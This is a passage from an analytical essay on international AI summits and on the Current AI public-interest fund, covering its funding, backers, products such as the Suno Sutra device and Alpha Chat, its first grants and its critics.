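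A rough comparison of funding also suggests that public interest AI did not take over the summit. Wildeford put the investment announced for France at $112 billion and the initial funding for Current AI at $400 million, a ratio of 280 to 1. The comparison is rough because investors expect a return and a fund for public goods does not need to build data centres. Wildeford also noted that nobody had made clear how many years the French investment would cover. According to CSIS, none of the companies that had written safety frameworks presented them on the main stage, which they used to show new products instead.

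Zvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* went further and described the summit as coordination against AI safety. That description fits Vance's speech better than it fits the statement, whose signatories praised the earlier summits but did nothing to continue their work.

### From Paris to Delhi and Geneva

After Paris, some safety advocates wanted to separate talks on frontier safety from talks on public interest AI. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, took up an Oxford proposal to divide future summits into two tracks. In one, the governments and companies most involved in frontier AI would continue the work begun at Bletchley. In the other, a much larger group would discuss public interest uses of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred a separate process for safety, outside the summits. He expected a combined meeting to produce weak agreements on every subject, and thought the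 United States would accept talks about a few very powerful models more readily than rules affecting the whole economy.

Separate tracks would stop public interest AI and frontier safety from competing for the same hours, but would help only if political leaders attended the frontier track and had something to decide there. Paris had tracks too, and safety still ended up in side rooms. Before Paris, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had suggested linking the two agendas instead, with countries that received help with AI promising in return to follow good safety practices. That would give public interest projects a part in safety, although most of the countries receiving help are not building frontier models.

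India, the next host, did not adopt either idea. It held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series in the Global South. The summit had seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI, and an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. Critics again complained that the event was a trade fair. Chief executives had a round table with government leaders, but trade unions and human rights groups had no equivalent meeting. The United States had withheld its support from the second safety report before the summit.

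The argument over extreme risk continued in Delhi, partly between people who sell AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for international coordination. Mensch, of Mistral, told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were "distraction tactics". Vance's question about who benefits from safety rules is a fair one to ask of Altman, whose company is among the largest in the industry. It is equally fair to point out that Mistral benefits from the absence of rules. Russell, who was not selling an AI model, told the Delhi summit that the companies were in an arms race that could wipe out humanity, and that only governments acting together could stop it, according to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist*. A week later, at a conference at UNESCO in Paris, he said that AI systems' behaviour in tests was producing "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering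 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for an end to the summits because the results were so limited. But the series has continued, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

Outside the summits, some people from the two camps have begun working together in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, whose organisation Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data online. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, is on the steering committee. Like the French organisers, the coalition wants to stop a handful of companies from deciding how AI develops,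 and to help countries other than the United States and China work together. It also plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", so its members will have to settle the dispute over open-weight frontier models.

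## Current AI's money, projects and critics, 2025–2026

Current AI is the fund that grew out of the summit's plan for a public interest platform. It launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). The commitments were tiny compared with the investment announced in Paris that week, so Current AI could hope to make a difference only by choosing its projects well.

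Current AI chose three areas of work. Under "data", it would open up useful local datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Under "openness", it would pay for standards and tools that anyone can adapt. Under "accountability", it would pay for transparency, audits and public involvement. Tisné told Kahn that governments already hold much of the data people need, but that the public cannot easily get it. He also wanted to support small models built for one use, which he considered easier to deploy safely than large ones because developers can more easily make sure they do not discriminate.

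### Pledges, payments and backers

The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The nine country partners were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. India, which co-chaired the summit, was not among them but later became Current AI's first partner in building a product.

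The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that France gave €100 million, about a quarter of the total at the exchange rate of the time. The launch announcement gives no amount for anyone else. It describes the other eight governments as "supporting" the partnership, which may not mean paying for it. However, Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* (2025) reported that some of the money would come from Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. If their contributions were small, companies and foundations supplied most of the money for a body that is supposed to be a public alternative to the market.

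Kahn called the $400 million pledged to Current AI an "initial endowment", but there is no public figure for how much of it the partners have paid in. The MacArthur Foundation writes on its website, in *Technology in the Public Interest*, that its grantmaking "contributes to the Foundation's commitment" to Current AI and to another programme, Humanity AI. That suggests the foundation counts some grants it makes itself towards its pledge. If other funders do the same, part of the $400 million will never reach Current AI's accounts, although it may still pay for public interest work.

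The total has hardly changed since the launch. In July 2026 The Next Web still put it at just over $400 million. Raising $2.5 billion in five years requires an average of $500 million a year. If the five years began with the launch, Current AI now needs about $590 million a year, which is more than it has raised in total so far.

Eleven technology leaders backed the project in an open letter two days before the launch. (Kahn counted ten, but the announcement lists eleven.) They were:

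- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face
- Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI
- Eléonore Crespo of the software company Pigment
- Fidji Simo of Instacart, who also sat on OpenAI's board
- Anastasia Stasenko of the French AI company Pleias
- Jonas Andrulis of the German AI company Aleph Alpha
- Patrick Pérez of Kyutai, a French research laboratory
- Ren Ito of the Japanese start-up Sakana AI
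- Brent Hoberman, an investor who chairs Founders Forum Group
- Niklas Adalberth of the Norrsken Foundation

Several of the letter's signatories run companies that would save money if somebody else paid for shared data and open tools. Macron said openly that the project would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". The letter therefore shows that smaller AI companies saw a use for Current AI, but it is weaker evidence that the public would benefit.

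### From a fund to a "public option"

Current AI spent most of its first year getting organised. In posts on social media, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and began looking for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. She is a Lebanese engineer who founded littleBits, which made snap-together electronic blocks for children, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

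Tisné chairs Current AI and leads the AI Collaborative, one of its core funders. He was also France's envoy for public interest AI when France became a core funder. New institutions often depend on one well-connected founder, but Current AI asks other organisations to be accountable, and it would be better placed to do so if its chair were more independent of its funders.

Bdeir described her strategy as "fund, build, bridge" in an interview edited by Graham, in *Open Source Is Mischief*. Under Fund, Current AI gives grants to people already making public interest technology. Under Build, it develops products with partners and releases them for anyone to use. Under Bridge, it connects the people involved so that separate projects become a movement.

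She wants a complete set of open AI technology, from hardware to applications, which she calls a "public option" and compares to the World Wide Web. This is much more ambitious than Tisné's datasets and small models, which fitted the French Commission's advice to stay out of a race with American companies.

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Bdeir gave her reasons for going further, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). She was worried about wearable and home AI devices, such as Meta's smart glasses. Once a company controls a popular device, start-ups write software for it and come to depend on it. She thought this had happened with the iPhone, and that an open device would give start-ups an alternative. This is a reason why a public option might need hardware, but it leaves open how Current AI could afford to compete in that market.

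### The language device

Current AI's first product was Suno Sutra, a handheld device that works in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, built the prototype in five or six weeks and showed it in Delhi on 20 February.

The sample application is for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks aloud about something nearby, and the device takes a photograph. One model turns the speech into text, and another translates the text into English. A language model then answers the English question using the photograph. The translation model translates the answer into the user's language, and a speech model reads it aloud. Everything runs on the device, so no recording has to go to a company's servers.

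Fitting the models onto a small machine meant storing their numbers less precisely, a technique called quantisation that usually makes a model less accurate. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said his team had avoided any loss, but he gave no figures. In the demonstration, the device answered a question in English by correctly naming three brands of chocolate bar on a table. This was a fair first test, but easier than answering a question in a less widely spoken language on a noisy street.

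A chain of models can also fail at any step. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 77% of answers would contain no mistakes. Good results for each model separately would therefore not establish how well the device works. The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement of Suno Sutra.

Translating through English raises a problem closer to the device's purpose, because translation lets more people put questions to an AI system but does not give the system their knowledge. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the Delhi summit, told the same session about a film in which a young woman in Jharkhand labels pictures for an American firm. She marks a worm as harmless because she knows from her local forest that it eats only dying leaves, and her manager tells her off for getting it wrong. A model trained on the manager's labels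 would make his mistake in all 22 languages. Developers can at least replace the language model in Suno Sutra, because the design is open.

Bhashini handles about 15 million requests a day on its servers, according to its chief executive, Amitabh Nag. That figure covers Bhashini's existing service, not the new Suno Sutra device. Suno Sutra is still a "reference device", a design for developers to build on, Asianet Newsable reported when Bhashini and Current AI launched a competition around it. Twenty teams are to receive developer kits, and the winners can share prizes of up to 8 million rupees (under $100,000) and may get to deploy their work with government departments. The organisers also want entrants to make the device smaller and more efficient. The device has worked in a demonstration, and the competition may show whether people find it useful.

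### The map, the chatbot and the Sakana agreement

Around the start of July 2026, Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of existing open-source AI. Version 0.1 lists 421 products from 228 organisations: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). Current AI also released the underlying files under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Willison, a software developer, was more excited about the files than about the map.

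A map like this could help a funder avoid paying for something that already exists. But another 24,400 items have not yet been researched and scored, so the detailed part covers less than 2% of what Current AI has found. An empty space on the map may only mean that nobody has looked there yet. The small number of datasets fits Tisné's view that data is the bottleneck, but for the same reason it cannot confirm that view.

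Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, in Geneva the same month. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. The speed suggests that much of what a chatbot needs is already openly available. It is weaker evidence of quality, and The Next Web reported no test results or user numbers.

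Alpha Chat is the product closest to a public option, and it shows the main financial difficulty with one. Once a dataset is made, each use costs very little, but a chatbot uses computing power for every answer, so a free one costs more to run as more people use it. The partners can donate enough for a demonstration, but a service for millions of people would need reliable funding for as long as it ran.

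Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI to build shared open technology for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that large models serve badly. The Next Web gave no budget or completion date for the work. Sakana and Hugging Face had both been listed as supporters of Current AI since its launch. Working with supporters is not improper and may be hard to avoid in open-source AI, but if the work involves payment, Current AI should publish how it chose them.

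### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

Bdeir has made culture a theme of the grantmaking, partly because of an experience with an image generator. She once asked it to make a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fasting in Ramadan. The image showed tiny portions, orange hummus and no water. When she looked into the cause, she found that many pictures of the Arab world show it as Western outsiders imagined it. After joining Current AI, she set up a grant programme called Culture Preservation.

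The grants come to 0.8% of the $400 million. Current AI also has staff and products to pay for, but the grants are its only spending with a public figure. Humanity AI, the other programme the MacArthur Foundation supports, awarded more than $18 million to its first grantees, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. A slow start can be a sign of care, and giving away $400 million in a hurry would have been worse, but Bdeir herself says there is only a short time to change how AI develops.

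When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She is right about some of the grants. A good dataset for a language with few speakers may cost very little by AI industry standards, and it can succeed even if only those speakers benefit from it.

The reply works less well for the public option. In Delhi, Bdeir had said of the dominant companies' financial scale and ambition that "if we don't match it, we don't really have a chance" of offering a real alternative. A free chatbot that few people have heard of is not much of an alternative to commercial ones. Current AI can judge its grants by their effect on particular communities, but it will have to judge a public option partly by how many people choose it.

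### Who benefits

Some of Current AI's doubters want public interest AI themselves. Birhane would rather fund independent audits and legal action than more AI, and by that standard it is a problem that Google and Salesforce are core partners. Google develops some of the systems that an independent auditor would most want to examine. No report suggests that it has interfered with a grant, and one of the first grants pays for audit tools. The real test of the fund's independence will come when a grantee wants to publish something damaging about a funder's product. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had warned at Bletchley against entrenching a handful of companies, and a fund that depends on one of those companies needs clear rules to avoid doing so.

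Birhane also feared that companies would gain more from shared data than the public would, and the African language datasets show how hard that is to prevent. Bdeir says that large companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she says, missionaries' Bible translations have become training data before the speakers agreed to anything. But if Current AI's grantees release their datasets to everyone, those companies can use them too, and they have the most computing power to do so. The speakers may get better tools, and the companies would get the data without paying to collect it.

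A licence could limit commercial use or require a share of the benefits, but it would make the data less open. The Amazon project avoids this problem by keeping data where it comes from, but outsiders then cannot build on it. Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data, but she considers it progress that they have to deal with the question.

The people behind the Paris summit had not solved this problem either. In Delhi, Tisné pointed to the Māori view that any information about Māori culture is part of that culture, which would give the community a say in its use. He thought the answer was to combine open software with tighter control of data. Bouverot suggested letting living artists refuse the use of their work and treating older material as common property. For health records, she wanted a trusted institution that would share data with researchers but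 perhaps not with insurers. She said she was not sure of the solution beyond that.

The legal action that interests Birhane depends on laws, which no fund can supply. Many people interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* saw a contradiction in leaders praising public interest AI while attacking regulation. Soon after the summit, the European Union gutted a planned directive that would have helped people seek redress when AI systems violated their rights. An audit can show that a system treats someone unfairly, but without a law to rely on, that person may have to hope that the company changes it to avoid embarrassment.

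### Spending on safety

Current AI's launch announcement listed "trust and safety" and auditing among its main concerns. By July 2026 this had led to the safety tools in Alpha Chat and the grant for audit tools. None of the projects reported by then tests frontier models for dangerous abilities or studies how to keep such models under human control. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a separate project at the Paris summit, Robust Open Online Safety Tools, had $27 million from backers including OpenAI and Google. That is more than eight times the value of Current AI's first grants.

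Bdeir sees a link between openness and safety. She argues that AI systems are already used in policing, immigration and war, and that outsiders can properly examine their mistakes only if the systems are open. But she also says that "we can't sell openness for its safety values on its own". At the moment, fear of depending on American technology persuades governments. Appealing to that fear is a practical way to raise money, but it gives Current AI little reason to spend that money on addressing the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

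Openness also limits what the safety tools in a product like Alpha Chat can do, because anyone who runs an open-source chatbot on their own machines can remove those tools. This matters little if the underlying model has modest capabilities, but it would matter much more if Current AI matched the leading companies, as Bdeir said in Delhi that it must.
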